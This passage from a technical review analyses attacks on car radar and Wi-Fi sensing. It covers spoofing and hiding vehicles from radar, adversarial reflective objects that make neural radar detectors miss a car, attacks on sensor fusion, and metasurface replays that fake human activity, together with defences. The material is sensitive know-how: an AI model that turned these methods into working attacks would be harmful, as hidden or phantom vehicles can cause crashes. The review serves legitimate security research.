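Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, used the harder method of transmitting their own signal. A radar sends its sweeps in bursts called frames, often of 256 sweeps each. MadRadar listens to about six frames, estimates the sweep rate, the interval between sweeps and the interval between frames, and predicts when the next frame will start. At 33 frames a second, this takes 0.18 seconds. It then transmits sweeps of the same shape, timed to arrive when an echo from the false vehicle would. Changing the phase from sweep to sweep gives the false vehicle a speed, and changing the delay from frame to frame moves its position to match that speed. Because the device predicts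 the sweep instead of reacting to it, the false vehicle can appear nearer than the attacker.

An error of 20 nanoseconds in the predicted start time moves the false vehicle by 3 m. An attacker who transmits independently must also match the radar's frequency just as closely. If the two oscillators differ by one part in ten million, the radar measures a false speed of c × 10⁻⁷/2, or 15 m/s, whatever band it uses. Sun and colleagues removed this error by calibrating their equipment beforehand, but an attacker targeting a stranger's car would have to estimate it on the spot. mmSpoof largely avoids both problems because it returns the radar's own signal.

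Hunt and colleagues simulated 77 GHz radars and also built a physical attacker and victim, both working at 1.5 GHz.

| | Simulated, 77 GHz | Physical, 1.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in sweep interval | 0.14 ns | 19 ns |
| Average error in sweep rate | 0.025% | 0.066% |
| Distance error, 90% of cases | Within 1.28 m | Within 9.67 m |
| Speed error, 90% of cases | Within 0.12 m/s | Within 1.80 m/s |
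| Radar's range resolution | 5 or 21 cm | 6.1 m |

In the simulated accuracy test, the attack succeeded in over 90% of the 500 frames, and the table gives distance and speed errors only for those frames. For the short-range radar, 90% of these false targets appeared within 1.09 m of the intended distance, but the average error was 4.29 m, so the worst tenth must have missed by more than 30 m on average. Errors in the physical tests were larger mainly because the equipment could control timing only to about 40 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 6 m.

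### Removing a vehicle and moving it

To remove a vehicle, MadRadar exploits the threshold of the CFAR detector. The common cell-averaging version compares each cell of the range-Doppler map with the average of its neighbours. Suppose the background averages 1 unit, the detector requires ten times the average, and a car returns 500 units, well above the threshold of 10. If an attacker adds 100 units to the car's cell and to each of its neighbours, the threshold rises to about 1,000, while the car's cell holds only about 600. The car's echo is still there, but the detector no longer reports it. MadRadar produces this patch of clutter by aiming a false target at the real one and blurring the false target in distance and speed.

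Ordean and Garcia hid objects from a radar by raising the noise across its whole view, a year before Hunt and colleagues described MadRadar as the first attack to make a radar miss an object. MadRadar added the ability to hide one chosen vehicle while leaving the rest of the scene nearly untouched, which makes the attack harder to notice.

The attack works poorly against nearby vehicles. In simulation, with the attacker 75 m from the radar, detection fell steeply only for vehicles more than about 25 m from the radar. A car at half that distance returns an echo about 16 times stronger, so hiding it would take about 16 times the power. A hidden car would therefore reappear as the radar approached it, though at a closing speed of 100 km/h the radar would cover the last 25 m in less than a second.

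An ordered-statistic CFAR detector may resist better. It sorts the neighbouring cells by strength and bases its threshold on one of the ranked values, so a few strong cells have less effect. In Ordean and Garcia's experiment, noise hid every real object from the cell-averaging detector, but the ordered-statistic detector still found a corner reflector, a metal target shaped to return a very strong echo. Hunt and colleagues expect their attack to work on ordered-statistic detectors too, but they tested it only on cell-averaging ones.

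To move a vehicle, MadRadar removes the real one and adds a false one at the same time. Hunt and colleagues first tested this on a road, with the attacker and the radar stationary and 15 m apart. A car was driving away at about 9 m/s, but once the attack began, the radar showed it approaching at about 10 m/s. In a second test, the attacker's car drove at 13 m/s and the victim's at 4.5 m/s. During the attack, the radar stopped detecting the attacker's car and showed a false one approaching from 100 m. The real car reappeared when the attack ended. The researchers processed the radar signals afterwards, so neither car could react to what the radar detected.

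In all these tests, the attacker had to be in the direction where the false vehicle should appear. Sun and colleagues relaxed this requirement by using two roadside transmitters, at 10 degrees to either side of the radar's axis. The radar merged their signals into one obstacle between them, and changing the power of one transmitter moved the obstacle from 3 to 7 degrees. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 poster by Xiao, Zhou and Yan, places false objects at chosen angles in a ray-tracing simulator, with an average error of 2.67 degrees. At 40 m this is an error of 1.9 m, about half the width of a lane, so the false car could easily appear in the wrong lane.

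### Research radars and production cars

Duke's announcement of MadRadar makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, Kingery (2024) reports that the researchers emphasise they carried out every demonstration on real-world radar systems in actual cars at roadway speeds. The cars and speeds were real, but the victim radar was a software radio operating at about one-fiftieth of a car radar's frequency. Hunt and colleagues say that equipment for a full-scale version would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

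| Attack | Victim radar | Where the test took place | Who or what acted on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | Software radio | Through cables | Nobody |
| Sun and colleagues | 60 GHz evaluation radar | Car park, about 16 km/h | Driving software, through a driver |
| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz reference radar | Through the air, 4 m | Nobody |
| Vennam and colleagues | 24 GHz research radar | Outdoors, to beyond 100 m | Nobody |
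| Hunt and colleagues | 1.5 GHz software radio | Road, up to 13 m/s | Nobody |

None of these five attacks used the built-in radar of a production car. Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) did disturb the radar of a Tesla Model S, and Han and colleagues credit them with the first practical study of jamming against car radar. But Sun and colleagues note that the 2016 equipment produced simple noise, which a radar can recognise as interference, instead of matching sweeps.

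The physics should carry over to production radars that use the same sweeps, but the success rates may differ because a manufacturer's radar can filter, track and reject signals in ways that outsiders do not know. A useful next test would be to run mmSpoof against a production radar on a bench and record which false targets appear in the radar's final list of objects.

### Varying the sweep

Like a base station, a car radar can send unpredictable signals, which it does by changing its sweeps at random. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* lists many such methods from the wider radar literature. When Sun and colleagues gave each sweep a random starting phase, the false obstacle created by their own attack smeared out and produced no clear peak. Randomly changing the starting frequency also stopped the attack. *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposes random frequency hopping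 against both spoofing and interference, and supports it with simulations.

Hunt and colleagues also tested how an attacker could respond to random timing. They shifted the start of each radar frame by a random amount, nearly always less than 3 microseconds. Since a shift of one microsecond misplaces a false target by 150 m, MadRadar could no longer place a false vehicle at a chosen distance. The device then detected the randomisation and switched from placing false vehicles to spreading clutter over about 1,000 m of distance, which still hid the real vehicle. The radar could at least detect the raised background, as with noise attacks on drone sensing.

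mmSpoof is harder to stop with random hopping because, like the 5G replay, it returns whatever the radar sends. Vennam and colleagues argue on these grounds that BlueFMCW would not protect against their device. They concede that changing the sweep rate every time would, at the price of much more complicated processing, but they report no test of it.

Changing the sweep rate should reveal a false car because, by the range formula, it changes the measured distance to the false car but not to a real one. Suppose the radar alternates between its usual sweep rate and one twice as steep. A frequency shift that moves the target 20 m closer at the first rate moves it only 10 m closer at the second, so a device 35 m away creates a false car at 15 m and then at 25 m.

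Varying the time between sweeps should be just as effective. With a shift of 260 kHz, a delay of 3.8 microseconds adds a whole cycle to the false target's phase. Random delays of that size would randomize the phase and spread the false target across all speeds. A real car at 10 m/s moves less than 0.04 mm in the same time, so its phase would barely change. To compensate, an attacker would have to identify each sweep and adjust the returned signal before the sweep ended, unless the delays followed a repeating pattern that the attacker could learn.

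Recent designs pay more attention to how attackers respond to defences. *AttackDeceiver* proposes a waveform that interleaves phase-shifted sweeps, because existing defences may fail against an attacker who adapts. *Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks* (Yazar, Demir and Koç, 2025) addresses devices that digitally record a radar's signal and replay it. Defences also have to be adopted, and Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercially available millimetre-wave radar could randomise its sweep rate, sweep interval and frame length from frame to frame.

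Manufacturers may also come to vary their sweeps because car radars interfere with one another. In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in which every vehicle has an FMCW radar. They studied random hopping once per frame and once per sweep, and found a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic. They considered only accidental interference, but a radar that hops to avoid it would also be harder for an attacker to copy. Dense traffic also makes attacks harder to recognise, because a radar receives many sweeps from other vehicles that aren't meant to deceive it.

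Sun and colleagues tested a different defence that does not change the radar's sweep. They trained a model on the statistics of 3,000 genuine signals to flag unusual ones, and report an accuracy of 98.9%. The test set they describe contains 3,000 spoofed signals and no genuine ones, so a detector that rejected every signal would have scored 100%. The result therefore does not show how often the model would reject signals from real cars.

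### Resolution: a car is more than one point

A radar with a 1 GHz sweep has a resolution of 15 cm, so a car 4.5 m long covers 30 distance cells, and its bumper, wheels and body can show up as separate points, whereas a simple spoofing device produces only one. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that a high-resolution imaging radar with suitable software could distinguish mmSpoof's target from a real object, although the false signals could still degrade the radar's performance. They did not test this either.

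An attacker could respond by sending several copies with different delays. Sun and colleagues created four false obstacles at once, 10 m apart, and the same method could in principle place points closer together to imitate one car. Width is harder to fake. Suppose the attacker spreads antennas across the full 1.8 m width of a car 40 m ahead and makes the false car appear at 10 m. The signals arrive from within 2.6 degrees of one another, which at 10 m corresponds to a car 45 cm wide. The nearer the false car appears, the narrower it looks, unless the attacker can also distort the measured angles, as Sun and colleagues did for a single obstacle.

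None of these studies measured how many false cars a shape check would catch, or how many real ones it would reject. It might reject a motorcycle, which is also narrow, or a car partly hidden behind another, which may return only a few points. A network could learn the difference from examples, but it would have its own weaknesses.

### Following a target over time

Car software already tracks objects, mainly to predict where they will go next. Apollo, the software Sun and colleagues used in their tests, follows each object with a filter and matches new detections to existing tracks. If a detection fits none of them, Apollo starts a new track. The false obstacles still made Apollo brake and change lanes, so this form of tracking is not much of a defence.

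A stricter tracker would also check that speed and distance agree, as Bartoletti and colleagues proposed for the 5G replay. This check would have exposed the attack in one of mmSpoof's tests, where the distance fell from 30 m while the speed stayed at zero. In another test, the researchers controlled both values together. Small errors could still reveal an attack like that. If MadRadar's simulated distance errors of about 1 m changed from one frame to the next, the false car would seem to jump a metre in 30 milliseconds, or 33 m/s, while its Doppler shift stayed almost constant. The MadRadar paper does not report whether the errors vary between frames or stay fixed during an attack.

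Where a track starts can also help reveal a false target. Real vehicles usually come into view at long range or from the side, so a car that first appears 27 m ahead in an open lane is suspicious. An attacker could avoid this by starting the false target at the position of a real car and then moving it forward. The radar would then show one vehicle splitting into two, unless the attacker also hid the real one, as MadRadar can. But some real events look similar, such as a motorcycle pulling out from behind a lorry. A tracker that waited for more evidence would respond to these more slowly, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in each extra second.

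## Objects shaped to fool a neural network that reads radar

An attacker can also deceive a car radar without transmitting anything. Small reflecting objects attached to a parked car change its echo, which can make a neural network that interprets the radar data miss the car. Zhu, Miao and colleagues demonstrated this attack in *TileMask*, presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2023. Earlier that year, Chen, Li and colleagues had used passive objects in *MetaWave* to fool a radar that had no neural network. Comparing the two attacks helps separate the weaknesses of neural networks from those of radar itself.

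### What the network learns from an echo

A CFAR detector uses only energy levels, whereas a neural detector uses the pattern across many cells of a radar map, which also lets it classify the object. RODNet, the main network that Zhu and colleagues attacked, takes a series of range-azimuth maps, grids showing how much reflected energy arrives from each distance and direction. Successive maps also carry information about movement. For each possible object, the network outputs a position and a confidence score for each class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold and merges the rest.

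The network's developers train it on labelled maps, adjusting it until it gives high scores to the right classes in the right places. They do not specify which features of a car's echo it should use. That echo is a sum over many small patches of the car's surface:

S = Σ aᵢ · e^(jψᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of the echo from patch i, and ψᵢ is its phase, which depends on the patch's distance and direction.

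Zhu and colleagues calculated how much the network's confidence changed when they strengthened or weakened the echo from each patch. A few areas on the rear of the car, usually close to the strongest reflectors, accounted for most of the change. It is reasonable for a network to rely on these areas, because strong echoes contribute most to its input. But this reliance lets an attacker disturb the pattern of echoes while leaving most of the car uncovered.

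### Choosing the shape

A metal surface reflects radar waves almost like a mirror, so tilting it sends most of the wave away from the radar. Zhu and colleagues model the strength of the returning echo as

a = a₀ · e^(−θ²/2σ²),

where a₀ is the greatest strength, θ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction of the radar, and σ depends on the material. An object with many small facets at different tilts can therefore make some parts of a car look brighter to the radar and others dimmer. The facets cover the surface behind them, so their echoes replace the original ones.

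The attacker looks for the shape p that minimises

Σₑ M(X(p, e)) + α·A(p) + β·T(p).

Here X(p, e) is the radar map that the shape would produce in situation e, and M is the network's confidence that the map contains the car. A is the total area of the objects, T is the average tilt of their facets, and α and β are the weights on A and T. The last two terms keep the objects small and practical to make.

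The sum covers many simulated situations that vary in distance, orientation, speed and surroundings, and includes small errors in placing the objects. Without this variation, the attacker could produce a shape that works from one exact position and fails a metre further on.

A simulator predicts the radar map for any shape, so a program can calculate how a small change in each tilt would affect the network's confidence. The program then adjusts all the tilts to lower that confidence. The number of objects cannot change gradually, so the program alternates between adjusting the tilts and removing the facets that matter least. The calculation requires full knowledge of the network, which Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has.

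### A car missed in 93% of frames

The researchers mounted a research radar on a test car and drove it towards another car, from 20 m away to 2 m away. They made ten approaches in each of four places that they had not used when designing the objects. RODNet detected the car in 95% of 2,243 frames without the objects and in 7% of 2,316 frames with two of them attached. The two objects had a total area of 0.06 m², a few per cent of the area of a car's rear.

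Two plain metal boards at random angles had little effect, leaving the detection rate at 93% even though their total area was twice that of the faceted objects. Optimising the boards' size, position and angle lowered the rate to 70%. The boards were too simple to produce the pattern of strong and weak echoes that the faceted objects created.

RODNet never detected the disguised car beyond 8 m, but detected it in 20% of frames at closer range. A vehicle that first detects the car at 8 m, reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, can stop in time only from about 41 km/h or less. However, every approach began at 20 m, and Chen and colleagues give the usual maximum range of a vehicle radar as 160 m. The test therefore does not show whether the network would have detected the car from farther away, early enough for tracking software to keep a record of it.

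Zhu and colleagues included different orientations in the design but did not report results by viewing angle. Viewing angle probably matters because the reflection is mirror-like. A facet tilted 20 degrees sideways returns little signal to a radar directly behind it, but it reflects straight back to a radar 20 degrees to that side. At 10 m, the second radar would be 3.6 m to the side, about one lane over. A car in the next lane might therefore detect what the car directly behind misses.

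The attack also worked on networks the researchers had not used to design it. In the table, success means the network missed the car in a frame.

| Network | Objects designed for this network | Objects designed for RODNet |
|---|---|---|
| RODNet-hgwi | 87% | 65% |
| RODCSN | 85% | 50% |
| SENet | 95% | 72% |

Transfer makes the assumption of full knowledge less important, because an attacker could design objects for a public network and use them against a secret one. But RODNet-hgwi is a variant of RODNet, and SENet came third in a 2021 radar detection competition, so the results may not carry over to current networks with different inputs.

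The objects also worked on other cars of a similar shape. They succeeded in 88% of frames on a different make of saloon car, but in only 38% on a simulated SUV. A set designed for a pedestrian to carry lowered the pedestrian's detection rate from 89% to 5%.

### Passive tags against conventional processing

MetaWave, which shares four researchers with TileMask, used tags that absorb the radar wave, reflect it strongly or filter its polarisation (the direction in which its electric field oscillates). The target was a 24 GHz research radar that used standard Fourier and angle calculations to find distance, direction and speed.

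Chen and colleagues report that a single attempt succeeded 97% of the time against distance, 96% against direction and 91% against speed. For distance, success meant an error of more than 0.9 m, a missed object or a false one; for direction, it meant an error of more than 10 degrees. The threshold for speed was an error of only 0.19 m/s, much slower than walking pace, but the median error was 2.5 m/s.

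A passive tag of this kind weakens the real object's echo or produces a stronger one somewhere else, whereas an active spoofer shifts the frequency of the sweep to change an object's apparent distance. In one test, a pedestrian walked in front of a car-mounted radar while a tag disguised as a sign stood at the roadside. The system reported the sign, about 40 degrees to the side, and filtered out the pedestrian. This attack succeeded 89% of the time, partly because the system's processing discards the weaker of two echoes. A radar that reported both might still have shown the pedestrian.

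An absorbing tag delays detection but doesn't prevent it. The material weakens an echo by 20 dB, a factor of 100 in power. Since echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, a fully covered object that would normally be detectable at 50 m should become detectable at about 16 m. The delay could be enough to cause a crash at high speed but matters much less at low speed. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the material works only between 18 and 40 GHz, so it is ineffective against 77 GHz car radar.

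Chen and colleagues tested the tags in 20 places and in weather that included fog and snow, but mostly at distances of a few metres. In tests with a moving radar, its speed was 1 m/s. They did not test professional products. The success rate against distance measurements stayed above 94% when a tag was less than 7 degrees from its planned orientation, and above 90% at 12 degrees. A later paper, *mmVanish*, extends the vanishing attack to several radars.

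### How much of the failure comes from learning?

MetaWave shows that an attacker can optimise an object against a system that uses no machine learning. Its program simulated a tag, ran the radar's ordinary measurement algorithm on the result and adjusted the tag until the output was close enough to what the attacker wanted. In one comparison, tags that the researchers placed by judgement succeeded less than 5% of the time, while optimised tags succeeded more than 99% of the time. The attack also worked against a CFAR detector, which missed the hidden objects and reported the false ones.

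TileMask depends much more on learning, and the best evidence for this is the effect of retraining. When Zhu and colleagues trained RODNet to use more of the car's surface, the attack's success rate in simulation fell from 92% to 34%. Retraining could not have restored the car's echo if the objects had removed it, so nearly two-thirds of the original success seems to have come from what the network had learned to rely on. The rest could come from a weaker echo or from flaws that the retraining left in place.

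Zhu and colleagues did not report how a CFAR detector responds to the same disguised car. It would probably do better at short range. Suppose a car's echo is 500 times stronger than the background, the detection threshold is 10 times the background, and the objects remove 90% of the echo. The disguised car's echo would still be 50 times the background, so the CFAR detector would find it. At twice the distance, the echo would be about 31 times the background without the objects and only 3 times with them, so the CFAR detector would miss the disguised car as well.

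A false echo that closely matches a real one should mislead both neural networks and simpler detectors. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier spoofing method hid the car from RODNet, a neural network, in only 15% of frames. That method creates a strong false object near the real one, and a simple detector then reports only the stronger of the two. RODNet kept detecting the real car because the car's reflection pattern was still in the data. The test did not measure whether RODNet also reported the false object, so it is not evidence that neural networks resist false targets.

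Learning seems to make some systems harder to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) studied the close-range imaging that airports use to screen passengers, in which software combines a sensor's measurements from thousands of positions into a picture. It compared five classical and five learned algorithms for producing the picture, under attacks that added a transmitted signal to the measurements. It found that imaging was highly vulnerable overall, but that the learned algorithms were more robust.

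The mathematics suggests a reason. The simplest classical method multiplies the measurements y by a fixed matrix B to produce the picture. If an attacker adds y′, the result is

B(y + y′) = By + By′,

which is the true picture with a false one laid over it. A learned algorithm does not have to add the two so simply. Its training covers many real targets, so it may suppress details that do not fit them. Dorje and colleagues measured the genuine and attacking signals on real equipment but combined them in simulation, because low-cost hardware could not synchronise the two closely enough. They also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the imaging system, so they have not demonstrated a working attack on an airport scanner.

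### Small signals added to channel estimates

Networks that read Wi-Fi channel estimates have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues describe attacks that cause a gesture recogniser to give the wrong answer by adding interference to this data that is too small to notice.

Such small changes can have a large effect because the input contains so many numbers. A recording with 100 subcarriers, three antennas and 500 packets holds 150,000 channel values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by a weight of either w or −w and adds the results. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel, so they typically shift the total by about √150,000 · εw, or 387εw. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that none cancel. Changes of the same size then shift the total by 150,000εw, almost 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but they can be sensitive in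 the same way.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can change every number separately, which requires access to the stored data. An attacker with that access may have easier ways to falsify the result. Integrity protection would detect this kind of tampering, although it cannot authenticate an echo. Experiments on stored data therefore measure how sensitive a model is to such changes, but they do not show that anyone could exploit the weakness by radio.

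Sending the change over the air is harder. If the attacker transmits a signal U while the genuine device sends a pilot X, the receiver's channel estimate becomes

(H·X + G·U)/X = H + G·U/X,

where H is the genuine channel and G is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. To add a chosen change δ, the attacker must send U = δ·X/G, which requires knowing G. In the simple model above, a phase error of φ multiplies the intended effect by cos φ, so an error of 90 degrees cancels it and a larger one pushes the answer the wrong way. A single transmitting antenna also reaches all three receiving antennas at once, so the attacker can freely choose only a third of the 150,000 changes. The receiver's filters may remove some of what is left.

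An attacker can avoid the timing problem by changing the room instead of the signal. Kortz and colleagues cite Loki, an attack that misleads indoor radio positioning by placing objects. All these attacks alter the measurement of a real scene, unlike a forgery that fabricates the whole measurement of an event that never happened.

### Training the network and checking its input

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. If w now stands for the network's settings and L for its error, they look for

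min over w of [ max over p of L(w, X(p)) ].

The inner step finds the most damaging shape p for the current network, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. Finding a new attack at every step takes a lot of computing. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, also note that a network trained this way can still fail against a new kind of attack.

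Zhu and colleagues used a related but less demanding method for the retrained RODNet. They penalised the network for depending much more on the most important 30% of the car's surface than on the rest, and randomly varied the echoes from those areas during training. The method also worked on the other three networks, reducing the attack's success rate to between 30% and 46%.

The reported results do not show whether the retrained networks miss more ordinary cars. The average also does not show when the misses happen. Tracking software can fill the gaps if a network misses the obstacle in every third frame, but the car may detect it too late if the misses all come early in the approach.

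Another defence is to run a CFAR detector alongside the network and raise a warning when the detector finds a strong echo in the car's lane but the network reports nothing. At short range, this might catch a disguised car whose echo is still strong, but it would also bring back some of the false alarms that developers use neural networks to avoid. Kortz and colleagues cite mmGuard, a countermeasure designed against physical adversarial attacks on millimetre-wave radar.

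Chen and colleagues tried to detect passive tags with the method that Sun and colleagues had used to recognise spoofed radar signals, but the results were close to random guessing. The method relies on differences between transmitters, and a passive tag returns the radar's own signal.

### Adding a camera and lidar

Combining radar, camera and lidar is an obvious defence against an object that fools one of them. If each sensor independently missed one car in a hundred, all three would miss the same car only once in a million. That figure does not hold if a single object can fool all three, because the misses are then no longer independent.

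Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, built an object that targets camera, lidar and radar. Its colour pattern misleads the camera's network, and it reflects or blocks laser light in ways that mislead the lidar's network. Its metal surface deflects radar waves away from the receiver, so the car's echo falls below a CFAR threshold. The radar attack relies on ordinary reflection and does not depend on a neural network.

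The researchers tested the attack on an autonomous test vehicle and in simulators, and report that two small objects could hide a car continuously. In tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the attack led to potential collisions. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole perception system and could choose the road, the weather and the car to hide. These are strong assumptions, but an attacker who wants to cause a single crash needs to find only one suitable place.

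An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. Some systems use one sensor to find regions of interest and process the other sensors' data only within those regions. If the first sensor misses a car, the system may never process the other sensors' data on it. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024) attacks systems that combine a camera with lidar by manipulating only the camera, which is cheaper to attack.

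Zhou and colleagues found a similar imbalance in October 2026. They tested two object detectors and three distance-estimating models on recorded drives, altering either the radar data or the camera images. Errors of 200% in the radar's distance readings lowered the detectors' scores by 4% and 8%, while strong blurring of the images lowered both scores by 25%. The same blurring raised the distance models' average error to between two and five times its normal level, while the radar errors raised it by 13 to 21%.

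These systems withstand bad radar data largely because they make little use of radar. The detectors typically find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. A false radar target that matches nothing in the image therefore has little effect, but a real car that only the radar detects may also be discarded. This makes the design poorly suited to fog or darkness, when radar is most useful.

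The radar changes were also much cruder than TileMask. Zhou and colleagues did not design them to hide a particular car. Adding 10% more false points even raised both detectors' scores slightly. An average over a whole dataset would hardly change if a detector missed one car, even the one directly ahead. The results show that current systems tolerate corrupted radar data, but not that they would detect a car carrying objects designed to hide it.

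The rule for combining sensors also determines which attack is easier. If a car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool all of them to hide a vehicle but only one to cause phantom braking. If all the sensors must agree, the reverse is true. If two of three must agree, either attack has to fool two sensors, which the object from 2024 could do to hide a car.

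## Wi-Fi sensing: imitating a person who is not in the room

Unlike a disguised car, a physical deepfake imitates something that is not there. To make one, Kortz and colleagues recorded how a person walking, waving or breathing changed a Wi-Fi channel, then used a programmable metasurface to reproduce those changes while nobody moved. Their experiments, published in November 2026, used laboratory instruments and ordinary Wi-Fi devices in still rooms.

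The genuine devices transmit as usual. The attacker replays only a person's effect on the channel, by changing how a 36 by 25 cm panel reflects the signal.

### From a recording to a sequence of patterns

The recording is a series of channel estimates, one for each moment. For the estimate H*(t) at time t, the attacker needs a panel setting, or pattern, c(t) that gives

H_static + H_panel(c(t)) ≈ H*(t).

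In the simplest physical model, the panel's 256 elements together contribute

H_panel(c) = Σ rᵢ · Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the path by way of element i and rᵢ, the element's setting, is +1 or −1. The attacker cannot measure the 256 paths separately, and the formula ignores the influence of neighbouring elements on one another.

Kortz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the channel from the pattern. One part of the network has the form of the sum above, and the other treats the pattern as a 16 by 16 image and learns how neighbouring elements interact. The network needed about 30,000 channel measurements taken with known patterns before its error fell to the equipment's noise level, with most of the improvement between 1,000 and 10,000. At 70 packets a second, 30,000 measurements take about seven minutes. After the antennas were moved slightly, the already trained network needed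 fewer than 1,000 new measurements.

Nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ patterns, so a program uses the network to search for a good one. It calculates which changes to a pattern would bring the predicted channel closer to the recorded one. It repeats this from 32 starting points, then tests whether flipping single elements or pairs reduces the error further. The search takes about 3.5 seconds per measurement on a data-centre processor. A five-second recording with 100 measurements a second would take about half an hour, so an attacker must prepare events in advance and choose among them.

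### Why an earlier imitation left a trace

Earlier surfaces imitated only the Doppler pattern of movement. In *RISiren*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) switched a panel between reflecting strongly towards the receiver and reflecting very little. A switching cycle of 50 milliseconds produced a frequency of 20 Hz in the channel. Varying the cycle length allowed the panel to imitate the rising and falling Doppler frequencies of a person walking.

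In the tests, volunteers fell, sat down or stooped while the panel imitated walking. Five recognition systems reported walking in more than 90% of attempts on average. The rate dropped to 67% with the panel 7 m from the transmitter and to 10% at 10 m. The rate was a little over 50% with three receivers instead of one.

Jiang and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker does not need to know the victim's recognition system. Kortz and colleagues object that the attacker must still know which features the system uses. The choice of test systems supports this objection, since three of the five used the same Doppler features with different classifiers and the other two also relied on frequency patterns. The accuracy of a gesture recogniser that used signal strength fell below 25%, roughly what guessing among four gestures would achieve. The panel confused this recogniser, but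 the result does not show that an attacker could choose which gesture it reported.

The two-pattern method also leaves a trace in the raw channel. When a person walks, the reflected path changes length gradually, so the channel changes smoothly. A panel with two patterns makes the channel jump between two values, producing a rectangular wave. Converting the signal to frequencies largely hides these jumps, because a regular square wave has most of its power at the intended frequency, and the next component, at three times that frequency, has a ninth as much.

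Kortz and colleagues reproduced the attack and found the rectangular trace. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* also identifies the trace's abrupt changes as a way to detect the attack. A physical deepfake avoids this trace by using a separate pattern for each measurement.

### How close the copies came in the laboratory

Kortz and colleagues measured error as the energy of the difference between the copy and the recording, divided by the energy of the recorded channel. For one pair of antennas at one frequency, their copies of walking, clapping and sitting down had errors of −37.3 to −36.3 dB, or about 0.02% of the recorded channel's energy. Two measurements of an unchanged channel differed by −41.1 dB on average, so the copies had 2.4 to 3 times the error energy of a repeat measurement.

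These percentages slightly overstate how close the copies are, because the recorded channel includes the direct path and the wall reflections, which the attacker does not have to forge. If the person's reflection carried 1% of the energy, the error would be about 2% of that reflection, which is still a close copy.

Matching several measurements at once is harder, because one pattern has to produce all of them. For one moment of clapping, the error was −34.1 dB across a 160 MHz band with one antenna pair, and −35.2 dB across 16 pairs at one frequency. When the copy had to cover all 16 pairs and the whole band, the error was −26.7 dB, about 28 times the energy of the repeat error, and the copy failed the test for a full match. At each moment, the panel's 256 two-way switches had to match 2,064 complex numbers (16 pairs × 129 frequencies), although neighbouring frequencies have similar values,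 which makes the task easier than that count suggests.

As the researchers added more artificial noise to the measurements, the attack's success rate approached 100%, because a noisy receiver cannot distinguish the copy from its own errors. Wider bandwidth and more antennas made the attack harder at the same noise level. A cheap sensor with one antenna and a narrow channel is therefore the easiest to deceive, and low cost is one of the main reasons to use Wi-Fi sensing.

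### Feedback that anyone nearby can read

To train the network, the attacker has to know how each pattern changes the victim's channel, and modern Wi-Fi often gives this information away. A router with several antennas can aim its signal at a laptop, a technique called beamforming, but it first has to learn the channel to the laptop. The router sends a known test signal, and the laptop measures the channel H and factors it as

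H = U · Σ · V†,

where V describes the combinations of router antennas that reach the laptop best and † is the conjugate transpose. The laptop sends V back in compressed form. This beamforming feedback is unencrypted.

Wi-Fi beamforming feedback was already a privacy problem. In *Lend Me Your Beam*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to detect whether anyone was at home from 20 m outside the building. They recognised occupied homes 82.7% of the time and empty ones 96.7% of the time. Walls and distance weaken the signal, but anyone who can still decode the feedback gets exactly the values the laptop measured indoors. The paper also reports that over 73% of commercial devices send this feedback, while only about 6% allow software to capture full channel estimates.

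An attacker with a panel can use the same messages to train the neural network by setting a pattern on the panel and recording the resulting feedback. During the attack, the laptop correctly measures a channel that the panel has altered and reports it in a genuine message, so the attacker does not have to forge any data.

Kortz and colleagues tested this method on three published systems that estimate breathing from beamforming feedback. The original recording was of a person breathing 10 times a minute. The systems estimated 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the copy, although the researchers had not designed the attack for any of them. A breathing rate is a single number from a slow, regular signal, so it is easier to imitate than a whole activity. The published results also cover only one rate, and an attacker might want to imitate another.

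### Learning the channel in other ways

An attacker can work without the feedback. Kortz and colleagues rebuilt a victim's Wi-Fi setup in another room, with the same types of device and antenna in the same positions. They trained the network there and moved the panel to the original room. In another test, they placed their own antenna in the victim's room, in the mirror-image position of the victim's. When they then steered the panel's reflection to the opposite side, it affected the victim's antenna roughly as it had affected theirs.

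Both tests used a classifier trained on genuine recordings of clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It was 92% accurate on new genuine recordings. Random guessing among the five activities would be right 20% of the time. The classifier assigned the false signals to the intended activity 58% of the time with the mirrored antenna and 34% of the time with the replica room.

The replica did worse partly because even genuine movements recorded there were hard for the victim's system to recognize. It labelled only 46.7% of them correctly. The attack might succeed more often with a better replica, or if the victim's classifier coped better with unfamiliar rooms. Developers want classifiers to have that ability for ordinary use, so improving the sensor could also help the attacker.

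The last experiment required no knowledge of the sensing system. The researchers measured the reflections of three motionless objects and made the panel imitate each one at seven receiving antennas. Each imitation resembled its own object's reflection more closely than any two of the objects' reflections resembled each other. This remained true when they moved the panel along a track of about 44 cm. Imitating a moving person from an unknown direction would be much harder.

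### What encrypting the feedback would fix

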